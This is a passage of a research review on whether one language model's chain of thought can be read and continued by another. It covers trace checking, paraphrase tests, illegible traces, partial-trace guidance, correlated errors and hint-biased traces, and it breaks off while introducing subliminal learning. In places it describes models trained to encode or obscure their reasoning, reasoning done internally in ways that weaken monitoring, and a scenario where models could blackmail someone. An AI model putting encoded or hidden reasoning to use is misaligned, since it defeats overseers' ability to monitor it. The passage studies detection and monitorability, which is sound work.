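Roytburg and colleagues asked small models whether a trace was correct. Some of the wrong traces were the writers' own failed attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the others by inserting a mistake into a correct trace and carrying it through to the conclusion.

On MATH, Phi-3-Mini checked traces better when they came from writers with high first-order utility. Utility correlated at about 0.9 with precision, the share of flagged traces that were wrong. Its correlation with F1, which combines precision with the share of wrong traces caught, was 0.85 for inserted errors and 0.81 for natural ones. Controlling for length reduced those two figures to 0.75 and 0.58. These results exclude OpenReasoning-32B, one of the 12 writers.

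The result depends on the checker. For Llama-3.2-1B, the correlation with F1 on inserted errors was −0.61, but that model did worse than chance at the task, so its correlations mean little. For OLMo-3-7B, the relation was strong for inserted errors and almost absent for natural ones.

On LSAT with inserted errors, higher utility was associated with fewer false alarms but didn't help Phi-3-Mini catch more mistakes. On GPQA, no positive relation remained after controlling for length. A small model can check a line of algebra against the line above it, but it can't confirm a chemistry fact it doesn't know. The same models could continue a GPQA trace to the right answer but were close to chance at judging one.

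### What a failed transplant can mean

The simplest explanation for a failure is that the reader didn't understand a step that the trace states in full, or didn't give a usable answer. On LSAT, the program could not extract an answer from about 15% of Phi-3-Mini's attempts, even after the forcing cue. Comparing writers on the same problem helps rule out a weak reader. If Phi-3-Mini succeeds with Kimi-K2's trace but fails with GPT-OSS-120B's, it is strong enough for the problem, and the difference lies in the text.

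A trace may also skip steps that its writer did internally. Emmons and colleagues would give it a low score for coverage even if every sentence were clear. Skipped steps can now be large. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model tested, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A model that can do this much work internally could write an accurate outline that a small model can't complete.

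Two other causes concern how the writer uses its own text. The writer may give words meanings that an outsider doesn't know, or it may reach its answer without using what the text says. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) presents tests to detect both. In these tests the writer rereads an altered version of its own trace, and no second model has to answer.

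For shorthand, GPT-4o mini paraphrases the trace, keeping the meaning and the approximate length. Let $p$ be the probability that the writer gives its original answer after the original trace, and $q$ the probability after the paraphrase. The score is

$$\text{Paraphrasability}=\frac{\log q-\log p}{-(\log q+\log p)}.$$

The score is 0 if the paraphrase makes no difference and approaches −1 as the answer becomes impossible to recover from the paraphrase. Replacing the trace with one of the same length about an unrelated task tests whether the trace's content affects the answer. If the writer is just as likely to give its original answer, the content didn't matter.

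Liu and colleagues tried the tests on versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think that they had trained to misbehave. One version wrote its reasoning in a fixed code that replaced numbers and key terms with other words. Another wrote about a different task, such as calendar dates for a question about binary strings, and then answered the original question. The paraphrase test detected the coded version, and the replacement test detected the one with irrelevant text. The paraphrase signal weakened as training continued, most clearly on a task about finding the largest island in a grid.

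The paraphrase score is easy to misread when the writer is nearly certain of the answer. A drop in the answer's probability from 99% to 90% gives a score of −0.83, while a drop from 50% to 25% gives only −0.33. Liu and colleagues provide some context by comparing each model with the same model before the special training, but a raw score near −1 doesn't necessarily mean that the writer depended on a code.

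These tests help interpret a failed transplant. If paraphrasing the trace ruins the writer's own answer, shorthand is a likely reason other models fail. If the writer answers just as well with an unrelated trace, a reader's failure is weak evidence of how the writer got its answer. If the writer needs the trace's content but can use a paraphrase of it, skipped steps or a weak reader are more likely explanations.

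The readability of a trace doesn't show which case applies. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) warns that people are tempted to treat a legible trace as the actual process behind the answer. A trace about calendar dates can be easy to read, but it won't help anyone answer a question about binary strings.

### Illegible traces and faulty hosting

Some traces are unreadable even to people. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 100 GPQA questions without their answer options and had GPT-4o grade how illegible each trace was. The average score was 4.30, and 29.4% of the traces scored 7 or more. Some traces broke down into strings of unrelated words.

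A later rerun suggests that much of this came from the company hosting the model. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran Jose's code with a different host. The average score fell to about 2.3, and no trace scored above 5. On the questions whose original traces were least legible, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%.

Jose accepted in a comment that a bad set-up had contaminated the results and that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. He maintained that a model might still make some use of text that people can't follow. The rerun doesn't rule that out, since it shows only that the new host's legible traces coincided with better answers.

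Faulty hosting is thus another reason a transplant can fail, unrelated to how a model reasons. Roytburg and colleagues also used an outside host for DeepSeek-R1, but the model ranked third in their comparison, which suggests that the traces they received were mostly intact.

OpenAI's o3 seems to be a different case. A comment on *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes it writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter thinks o3 drifted into such phrases because its training didn't reward a humanlike style, and doubts that they are an efficient code because they repeat words. One could test this by replacing the phrases and checking whether o3 still reached its answer. Grading by a language model would not be enough. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes limitations of that method and the difficulty of reproducing the behaviour in open models.

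### Closed models

Outsiders can't run a transplant test on most closed models because they can't get the traces. Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because their developers' interfaces return only a summary of the reasoning.

A summary is a poor substitute for the trace because it may drop a step or state the answer earlier and more plainly. It may also replace private shorthand with ordinary English, so that a reader that would have failed with the trace succeeds with the summary. Roytburg and colleagues suggest measuring transfer utility on summaries in future work, while noting that these are processed versions of the reasoning. An outside researcher would need the raw text from the developer to test the traces themselves.

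## Whether a partial trace lets a weaker model solve what it could not solve alone

A model that gets more problems right with part of a trace may only have become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Averages such as transfer utility don't show whether the trace let it solve problems it could not solve alone. Two ICLR 2026 papers seem to disagree on whether this happens. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, report that as little as 20% of a stronger model's trace let weaker models solve problems they had previously failed. Li and Goyal (2026), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, gave ten models partial traces for hard mathematics questions, and none solved more than 9.2% of them.

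### Potential

Bachmann and colleagues define the *potential* of a partial trace as the probability that a model reaches the correct answer by continuing from it. For a question $x$, a trace up to token $t$, written $c_{<t}$, and a correct answer $y^*$,

$$\text{pot}(c_{<t};x)=P(y=y^*\mid c_{<t},x).$$

They estimate it by letting the model continue $N=128$ times and counting the correct answers:

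$$\text{pot}_N(c_{<t};x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[y^{(n)}=y^*].$$

This is free continuation, with up to 32,000 tokens for the partial trace and the model's own reasoning together.

A 1989 AIME problem asks for the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1. It becomes easy once a trace includes the identity $n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)+1=(n^2+3n+1)^2$, because setting $n=28$ gives the answer, 869. To use invented figures, if a model solved the problem in 26 of 128 runs without that line and in 115 of 128 with it, the line would have raised the potential from 0.20 to 0.90.

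Bachmann and colleagues first measured potential by having each model continue its own correct traces on the 2024 AIME, with each trace divided into 20 chunks. Depending on the model, 36% to 62% of the traces had a single chunk that raised the potential by at least 40 points, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in a few steps. The potential also fell often, and only 15% to 45% of the traces had no drop of more than 10 points from one chunk to the next.

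They also prove that the average potential over a model's correct traces can't fall as the traces get longer, because selecting traces with correct endings also favours steps that made a correct ending more likely. The proof assumes that the same model writes and continues the trace, so it doesn't cover transplants, where a partial trace can lower the reader's accuracy even if the writer went on to the right answer.

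In the main transfer experiment, Qwen3-0.6B continued partial traces from Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B on the 2025 AIME. Its accuracy rose quickly with traces from either model, but rose more with those from Qwen3-32B, which belongs to the same family. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B also improved when given as little as 20% of a solution by Qwen3-235B. That text came from the summary Qwen3-235B writes after it finishes reasoning. A fifth of such a summary probably helps more than a fifth of a raw trace, because the summary leaves out dead ends and is written after the answer has been found.

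Bachmann and colleagues do not report checking whether the partial traces already contained the answer. This probably matters little at 20% of the trace, since AIME traces tend to state the answer late, but answers contained in longer portions could explain much of the improvement there. Cheng and colleagues did check, and found that models allowed to continue the reasoning often succeeded before the answer appeared in the trace.

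### Questions that a model almost never solves

Li and Goyal chose questions that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts. They put the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a stronger model's trace at the start of the weaker model's reasoning and let it continue. They call success with these partial traces *guidability*. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B, and the ten models that continued them in mathematics had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters.

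The 9.2% is the best result on the shared set, and the lowest is 3.0%. This set contains only questions that each of the ten readers had solved at most once in eight attempts. When each reader was tested on questions chosen only by its own failures, scores ranged from 19.7% to 35.0%. On coding, the seven readers scored from 20.9% to 47.3% on the shared set and from 36.2% to 56.4% on their own sets.

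All these figures are averages over the four lengths. The table lists each length separately and averages the paper's scores over the readers. All figures are percentages.

| Share of trace given | Mathematics, shared set | Mathematics, own sets | Own-set traces containing the answer | Coding, own sets | Coding, own sets, forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.9 | 15.0 | 6.1 | 23.5 | 16.0 |
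| 40% | 4.6 | 22.6 | 12.5 | 39.6 | 29.7 |
| 60% | 7.6 | 30.4 | 22.0 | 54.2 | 48.2 |
| 80% | 10.4 | 38.9 | 33.3 | 69.5 | 68.7 |

Li and Goyal consider even the mathematics scores inflated, because some of the partial traces already contained the answer. They subtract the share of such traces from each reader's score, which leaves 8.1 points on average. This is a minimum for the successes that did not depend on a stated answer, because the subtraction assumes that readers succeeded whenever the trace contained the answer. Li and Goyal found that readers often rejected the answer and moved to a wrong approach.

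For coding, the paper says that most of the partial traces already contain the answer. It bases this on the forced-answer scores in the last column, which average 41%, compared with 47% under free continuation, so further reasoning added little. But 41% is less than half of the attempts, and forced answers succeeded more often than not only at 80% of the trace. A model can also work out some of a program while writing it, so a correct forced answer doesn't prove that the trace contained the program.

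### How far the two results conflict

The biggest difference is the choice of questions. Bachmann and colleagues report average accuracy on an exam of 30 problems, some of which Qwen3-0.6B could probably solve alone, as it did in Cheng and colleagues' tests. For example, a model that solves 10 of the 30 problems 40% of the time and never solves the other 20 has an accuracy of 13%. If a partial trace doubles its success rate on those ten, its accuracy rises to 27%, even though no new problem has become solvable. Li and Goyal's selection rule would exclude most of those ten.

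That can't be the whole explanation, because Bachmann and colleagues say that the weaker models also answered previously unsolved questions. It matters which models had failed to solve them, because a problem too hard for a model with 0.6 billion parameters may be routine for one with 7 billion. Li and Goyal's shared set excludes every problem that any of ten models, two of them with 32 billion parameters, solved more than once in eight attempts.

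The readers' own-set scores are closer to Bachmann and colleagues' experiment, and there the results conflict much less. With 20% of a trace, readers solved 15% of questions that they had almost never solved before, and at most 6.1 of those 15 points could have come from traces that contained the answer. The weakest readers tended to have higher own-set scores than the strongest, probably because their failures included more problems of moderate difficulty. R1-Qwen-1.5B scored 28.4% on its own set and 3.0% on the shared one, while R1-Qwen-32B scored 22.5% and 9.2%.

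It is uncertain how much of the 15% is due to the trace. A model that solves a question one time in four has a 37% chance of solving it at most once in eight attempts, so the readers could already solve some of the selected questions some of the time. Li and Goyal don't report a fresh set of attempts without the trace, which would provide the baseline. This problem matters less for the shared set, because ten models are unlikely to have all been unlucky on the same question.

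Where the decisive step falls in a trace may explain much of the remaining variation in how much a partial trace helps. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) plotted a model's accuracy on five problems as they gave it more of a correct trace. Accuracy stayed near zero until the trace revealed a key step, such as the theorem to use, and then rose sharply. If most hard problems behave like this, the first 20% of a trace will help a great deal on the few where that step comes early and hardly at all on the others. Average accuracy would then rise smoothly as the model sees more of the trace, even though accuracy on each problem jumps.

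Those five problems are illustrations, and the traces probably came from the model itself, since the researchers' main method was to sample it until it produced a correct one. If so, the model could occasionally find the steps on its own. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used human solutions to problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times. The researchers gave the model the opening of a solution, told it that this was a partial solution to build on, and looked for the shortest opening that led to at least one success. They found one for some problems, but for others no opening they tried was enough. One success doesn't show that the model could solve a problem reliably, and the explicit instruction, which an ordinary transplant lacks, may have helped.

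### Continuation within and across families

*Reasoning Relay* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model continues reasoning better when it comes from a model in the same family than from one in a different family. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-70B wrote solutions to the 5,000 test problems in MATH. Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.1-8B then continued each solution from three points, which the researchers chose using the log-probabilities the first model had assigned to its own words. The 25% point is where those log-probabilities add up to a quarter of the solution's total, so it need not be a quarter of the way through the text.

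Without help, Gemma-3-1B solved 36.3% of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B solved 47.8%. The table shows their accuracy with partial solutions, followed by the gain in percentage points.

| Writer | Reader | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-1B | 41.8 (+5.5) | 49.9 (+13.6) | 55.3 (+19.0) |
| Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 (−4.2) | 53.2 (+5.5) | 63.8 (+16.0) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-3-1B | 36.2 (−0.1) | 38.5 (+2.2) | 42.0 (+5.7) |
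| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 42.2 (−5.6) | 46.3 (−1.5) | 50.1 (+2.3) |

These results don't support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that a shared family plays a decisive role. Llama-3.1-8B gained far more from Gemma-3-4B's solutions than from those of its own larger relative, and it did worse with the first 25% or 50% of the relative's solutions than with no help. Gemma-3-1B also gained more from Gemma-3-4B, which is its relative, but since both readers did, the difference between writers is a simpler explanation. With the first 75% of Gemma-3-4B's solutions, the two readers had nearly the same normalised lift, 30% for Gemma-3-1B and 31% for Llama-3.1-8B.

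The paper supports its claim of a family advantage partly with a relative-gain score that doesn't match its reported accuracies. When Gemma-3-1B continues a Gemma-3-4B trace cut at 25%, the paper reports a gain of 0.37. The accuracies give a gain of 0.15 relative to Gemma-3-1B's unaided score and −0.39 relative to Gemma-3-4B's.

The set-up may also have made the openings less useful. Lu and colleagues put the partial solution in the user's message, directly after the question, without explaining what it was. They don't mention removing wrong solutions, and Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-70B got 32% and 39% of the problems wrong. Some readers may have followed a bad start on a problem they would otherwise have solved.

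Li and Goyal found that traces from the teacher a model had learned from did not consistently help it more than traces from other models. Qwen3-1.7B scored 25.6% with traces from its teacher Qwen3-235B, 33.4% with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 31.1% with traces from QwQ-32B. The comparison is rough because the three teachers' traces covered different numbers of questions. Bachmann and colleagues saw an advantage for Qwen3-32B's traces over GPT-OSS-20B's, but it is also hard to attribute to model family because the two models differ in size, style and training.

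### Returning to the original question after a distraction

Li and Goyal's other test measures whether a model can return to its own reasoning after an irrelevant passage. They call this *recoverability*, but it is unrelated to answer recoverability. A high score means the model abandoned the inserted text.

One study cut a model's own reasoning at one of five points, added "Wait. Let me think", inserted the beginning of the same model's reasoning about a different question, and let the model continue. The main results use 200 mathematics questions that all 15 models had solved in eight out of eight attempts, so failures can be attributed to the distracting text.

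On average, the 15 models still reached the right answer 74.9% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B did so 98.4% of the time, but AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 on ordinary mathematics benchmarks, did so only 33.4% of the time. Inserting passages written by other models made little difference to most scores.

The distraction lowered the average most at the very beginning, to 56%, compared with 77% when the model had already written a fifth of its own reasoning. Li and Goyal suspected that models need to restate the question before continuing. When they kept the model's first paragraph, which usually does this, the average for distractions near the start rose from 56% to 85%. Most transplants also begin with another model's text, but that text is about the right question and often restates it, so the problem is probably less severe for them.

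A model's training also affects how readily it abandons inserted text. Li and Goyal trained small Qwen2.5 models only on correct traces from three teachers. Those trained on AM-Thinking-32B's traces were worse at returning to the question than those trained on traces from QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B, although they did about as well on ordinary problems. Reinforcement learning then improved their scores on the distraction test by 15 to 29 points.

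This tendency could affect an ordinary transplant in either direction. A reader that sticks with whatever text it receives may agree with the writer even when the trace is wrong, and one that readily starts again may discard a useful trace. The two scores show no clear relation across the ten models that took both of Li and Goyal's mathematics tests. LIMO-32B, for example, had the lowest score for returning from a distraction, at 29.3%, but the third-highest for using guidance on the shared set.

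### Separating the trace from the reader

If a model almost never solves a problem alone but reliably solves it with a partial trace that doesn't contain the answer, the trace has supplied something the model lacked, such as an approach, a fact or a finished calculation.

A failure is harder to interpret, because another model's style of reasoning may confuse the reader. To test this, Li and Goyal gave all 15 models partial traces for problems they always solved alone, and the models still got 98.1% to 99.7% right. Li and Goyal conclude that the low scores on hard questions reflect the readers' own limits. The control shows that another model's text seldom stops a reader from solving a problem it can solve alone. It doesn't show that the reader can build on another model's steps, because a reader could ignore the trace and solve the problem again.

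Some failures clearly come from the reader. With 80% of a trace, R1-Qwen-1.5B solved 43.0% of the questions in its own set, although 46.2% of the traces already contained the correct answer, so it must have failed on some questions where it could have copied the answer. Forcing it to answer might have corrected some of these failures.

An experimenter could test whether a partial trace contains enough for a capable model by having the writer continue from the same point and comparing the result with the writer's attempts from scratch. If the writer gains a lot and the reader gains nothing, the trace contains a useful step that the reader can't exploit. If neither gains, the trace may not have reached its decisive step, or the writer may find the problem easy from the start.

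A reader may also lack a step that a person would hardly notice. In one problem examined by Bachmann and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to set up and solve two equations. Its potential rose only slightly after it derived the equations and found the first unknown, which looks like the hard part. It rose more when the model substituted that value to find the second unknown and added the two. A weak reader given everything up to that substitution could still fail, even though the trace already contained nearly all of the reasoning.

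## How shared training data, conventions and weights raise agreement

Models from different companies have usually trained on much of the same web text. Some have also trained on answers from the same teacher model, or started as copies of the same base model. Any of these overlaps can lead a reader model to the writer model's answer even when the trace alone doesn't determine it.

If the trace for the earlier patient with low calcium and albumin says only "apply the usual albumin correction", the result depends on which normal albumin value the reader learned. A reader that learned 4.0, the value the writer uses, gets a corrected calcium of 9.4, while a reader that learned 4.4 gets 9.7. Both follow the trace correctly, but only the first agrees with the writer.

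### How often models make the same mistake unaided

Shared habits are easiest to measure in answers that models give without a trace. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions.

| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
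| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42.3% |
| Expected if both picked a wrong option at random | 33.3% | 12.7% |

All model pairs on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than the random rate. Shared origins explain only a small part of this agreement. On HuggingFace, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared base architecture about 8, but the regression still predicts about 40% agreement for unrelated pairs of average accuracy. On Helm, a shared company added only 2 points.

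Accuracy mattered as well, because more accurate models had more errors in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure called CAPA. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the rate at which two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the rate expected of two independent models with the same accuracies. Then

$$\text{CAPA}=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

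which has the same form as normalised lift. Suppose two models each get 70% of a set of ten-option questions right. If they are independent, both are right on 49% of questions, and both pick the same wrong option on another 1% (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 9). If they actually agree on 60%, CAPA is 0.10 ÷ 0.50, or 0.2. The full version uses the probabilities that the models give to each option instead of their single answers.

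Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. CAPA rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise.

Two newer comparisons also found that which companies made two models is a poor guide to whether their errors are independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of which of two replies is better. Frontier judges from different providers had a mean error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini judges. The correlation was only 0.07 when a frontier judge was paired with an open-weight judge. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

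A transplant to another company's model of similar ability may therefore leave many shared habits in place. The 0.07 figure suggests that a much weaker reader would share fewer of them. That is another reason to use a much weaker reader, besides its inability to fill in missing steps.

Published information about lineage can also be incomplete. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of the set. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models, so an experimenter could easily have assumed they were independent and chosen one to write the chains of thought and the other to read them.

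### What this does to the argument from shared wrong answers

In the leaderboard data, two models often make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions. For such questions, this weakens the reasoning of Aggarwal and colleagues, who treated a shared wrong answer as strong evidence that the reader had used the trace because two models seldom make the same mistake by chance.

Suppose a writer gets 100 four-option questions wrong, and a reader without the trace gets 80 of those wrong too. At the average Helm rate, the reader would give the writer's wrong answer on 48 of them. If it gives that answer on 70 with the trace, the lift is 22 points. An experimenter who assumed random choice among the wrong options would expect only 27 matches without the trace and attribute a lift of 43 points to it.

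The Helm rate is an average, so it can't replace a measurement for the pair being tested. Questions also differ in how strongly they attract one particular mistake. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks, with five answers from each model to each question. For every pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If those models gave $B$ wrong answers to question $q$, of which $b(a)$ were the answer $a$, the estimate is

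$$h_q=\frac{\sum_a b(a)\,[b(a)-1]}{B(B-1)}.$$

When 20 wrong answers to a question split 16, 2 and 2 among three options, $h_q$ is 0.64, compared with 0.30 when they split 7, 7 and 6. A shared mistake is therefore much weaker evidence of a special link between two models in the first case than in the second.

The pairs still shared more errors than expected from this baseline and their error rates. Tieman and Markou also measured how alike the models' open-ended writing was, using a compression program that shortens a second text more when it shares patterns with the first. On a scale where 0 is the expected overlap in errors and 1 is the maximum, pairs with the most similar writing averaged 0.167 and pairs with the least similar writing averaged 0.086. Such a measure might help an experimenter choose readers when family names are uninformative, although its correlation with shared errors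 was a modest −0.22 after controls for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

The reader's own unaided answers are a better baseline for a transplant than the estimate from other models, because they include both the mistakes that every model tends to make on a question and those specific to the writer and reader. The clearest sign that the reader used the trace is an error that it never makes in repeated attempts without it. The estimate from other models is still useful for checking whether the writer and reader are more alike than most pairs.

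Models sometimes share an answer that is marked wrong only because the answer key is flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 MMLU-Pro questions on which all 37 models tested were marked wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models gave the same answer, and in six of those cases the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. The models probably agreed in those six cases because their answer was correct.

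### A biased trace given to the same model, a relative and another model

Subtracting the matches a reader gets without the trace corrects for what the writer and reader already had in common, but not for a shared tendency to continue the text in the same way. When the same model is both writer and reader, it continues from any point in the trace much as it would have when writing it, so agreement partly measures the model's consistency with itself.

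*Thought Branches* transplanted traces that a model wrote after seeing a hint (such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)") into a prompt without the hint, and had the same model continue them. The more of a trace the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually, with no jump at any single sentence. The word "Wait", which often precedes a change of mind, appeared 30% less often in the hinted traces. The researchers conclude that the hint slightly biases many decisions, such as which fact to recall and whether to backtrack.

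The model without the hint didn't notice the bias and reject it, but it may have had the same blind spots as its hinted copy. A small replication on a personal website, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, gave the traces to two smaller models. One was a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, like the 14-billion-parameter writer. The other was Qwen3-1.7B. The author used 36 distinct questions and sampled 100 continuations at each cut. These are the rates at which each reader chose the hinted answer:

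| Reader | Without the trace | With the full trace | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 14B writer itself (28 of the questions) | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.47 |

Copying probably accounts for part of these rises, because full traces tend to end with a conclusion and the author describes no step that removes it. As a control, the author transplanted the 14B model's correct traces. The rate of correct answers rose by 0.57 in the 1.5B model and by 0.48 in Qwen3-1.7B, so each model followed sound reasoning about as much as biased reasoning.

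Qwen3-1.7B followed the trace almost completely on most questions but very little on others, a split that its average does not show. The author compared its behaviour on the 35 questions that had both kinds of trace.

| Qwen3-1.7B's behaviour | Questions | Hinted answer, unaided | Hinted answer, with biased trace | Correct answer, unaided | Correct answer, with correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
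| Resisted the biased trace | 7 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Resisted the correct trace | 6 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Followed both | 18 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.97 |

The remaining four questions fitted none of these groups. The author concludes that the resistance came from the model's prior, not from spotting bad reasoning. The model resisted correct traces about as often as biased ones, which supports this conclusion. In both groups, it almost never gave the resisted answer unaided. It didn't need a strong belief in the alternative to resist, since it had chosen the hinted answer only 34% of the time in the second group.

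A reader whose prior gives the writer's answer some probability starts with a higher baseline and also seems to follow the trace more readily. Lift subtracts the baseline, so it removes only the first advantage.

It is tempting to treat the gap between 0.64 and 0.47 as the effect of lineage, but several other things could have produced it:

- The questions came from a set on which the hint had swayed the 14B model. Another model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 may be easy to sway on the same questions. The author names this as a likely contributor and suggests choosing questions at random, or ones on which Qwen3 is easy to sway.
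- Seven questions account for most of the gap. If Qwen3-1.7B had followed the biased trace on those as it did on the 18 in the last row, its average would have risen by about 0.16.
- There was only one reader of each kind. Distilled models may simply have weaker priors, as the author also suggests, in which case the 1.5B model would follow a stranger's trace just as readily.
- The scoring program failed to extract about 6% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers, and more than half on three questions.

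Qwen3-1.7B is also somewhat related to the 14B writer, which was built on an older Qwen model. A reader with no connection to Qwen might have shown a larger gap.

Another experiment in *Thought Branches* bears on whether a model responds better to text from its own weights. Four reasoning models worked through a scenario in which they could blackmail someone, and the researchers inserted sentences meant to discourage this. Sentences from other models had no effect on the next stretch of reasoning in 26.1% of cases, compared with 27.6% for sentences the same model had written in another context and 11.4% for sentences it generated at that point. Fit with the preceding text seems to have mattered more than authorship. In a second scenario, about whistleblowing, the model's own sentences from another context had no effect in 17.8% of cases, fewer than the 25.7% for other models' sentences but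 more than the 14.0% for handwritten ones. Single sentences inserted mid-trace may also be easier to ignore than a long transplanted passage.

### How much depends on the trace and how much on the reader

Giving every model's chain of thought to every model in a group can show whether the answer depends on the text or on the model reading it. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave each of seven reasoning models the traces from all seven, making 49 combinations. The questions came from ChaosNLI, a collection of ambiguous items, each labelled by 100 people. In two of its parts, MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, αNLI, the task is to choose which of two events better explains a short story.

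The researchers modelled the accuracy $y_{ij}$ of reader $i$ with traces from writer $j$ as

$$y_{ij}=\mu+\alpha_i+\beta_j+\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ the effect of the reader, $\beta_j$ the effect of the traces and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ whatever is left. They then calculated how much of the variance among the 49 scores each term explained. The table shows the part due to the traces when the reader had to answer at once.

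| Share of the trace given | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 4.3% | 32.4% | 41.7% |
| Nine-tenths | 65.2% | 43.9% | 83.5% |
| All | 99.5% | 98.6% | 99.4% |

It hardly mattered which model read the full trace. But the jump in accuracy over the last tenth suggests copying, and Chen and colleagues connect it to the way traces end, with statements such as "So A must be the correct choice." All readers that repeat the stated option have the same accuracy. Accuracy on partial traces is therefore more informative about the reasoning, and it depends a good deal on which model reads them.

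The percentages also describe differences between averages, which can be small. With their own full traces, the seven models scored between 61% and 69% on MNLI, so explaining nearly all the variance there accounts for a spread of only about eight points.

If related models understood each other's traces better, the effect would appear in $\varepsilon_{ij}$, because it depends on the particular pair rather than on the reader or writer alone. With full traces, which include the conclusion, this term accounts for at most 1.2% of the variance, so any lineage effect must be small. With nine-tenths of the trace, it accounts for 11% to 21%. Chen and colleagues don't report how much of that comes from related pairs.

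The reader had much more influence on the probabilities given to each option. On MNLI, it explained 83.3% of the variance in how far these probabilities were from the spread of human answers, while the full trace explained 8.7%. A reader may therefore adopt the writer's answer but keep its own ranking of the alternatives.

The researchers' method of calculating probabilities probably exaggerates this. They divided each option's raw score by the sum of the scores, so scores of 25, 15 and 15 become 45%, 27% and 27%. Softmax, the usual conversion, would give the first option more than 99.9%. Their measure therefore changes little even when the trace raises one option's score far above the others. They repeated the MNLI analysis with a softened softmax and got a similar result (77.1% for the reader), but that version also shrinks large differences.

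Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, kept the reader fixed and varied the model whose answers it predicted. The reader, GPT-5-mini, received a passage, a question about it and a model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to a second question about the passage. It did this with and without the model's trace, for 1,204 pairs of questions.

Llama-3-8B's traces improved its predictions of its own answers by 24.0 percentage points. They improved its predictions of answers from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B by 18.2 points on average, so about three-quarters of the benefit carried over to other models' answers. Hong and Roth infer that most of the useful content in the traces concerned the task and a smaller part was specific to Llama.

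The 5.8-point difference overstates how much of the gain is specific to Llama, because even the other two models' own traces helped less in predicting them. Qwen's own traces raised prediction accuracy by 22.3 points and Mistral's by 18.4, an average of 20.3. Llama's traces raised accuracy for those two models by only about 2 points less. Replacing GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-R1 as the reader made a bigger difference, reducing the gain from Llama's traces in predicting Llama from 24.0 points to 17.9.

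Some of these gains may come from traces that state the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and according to the trace, the passage doesn't mention that office. This nearly reveals the model's reply that the question had no answer. The experiment also can't show whether a model related to Llama would read Llama's traces better, because GPT-5-mini was the only reader in the main test.

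### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models with the same weights might also pick up things from each other's text that nobody else can see. The main evidence is *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

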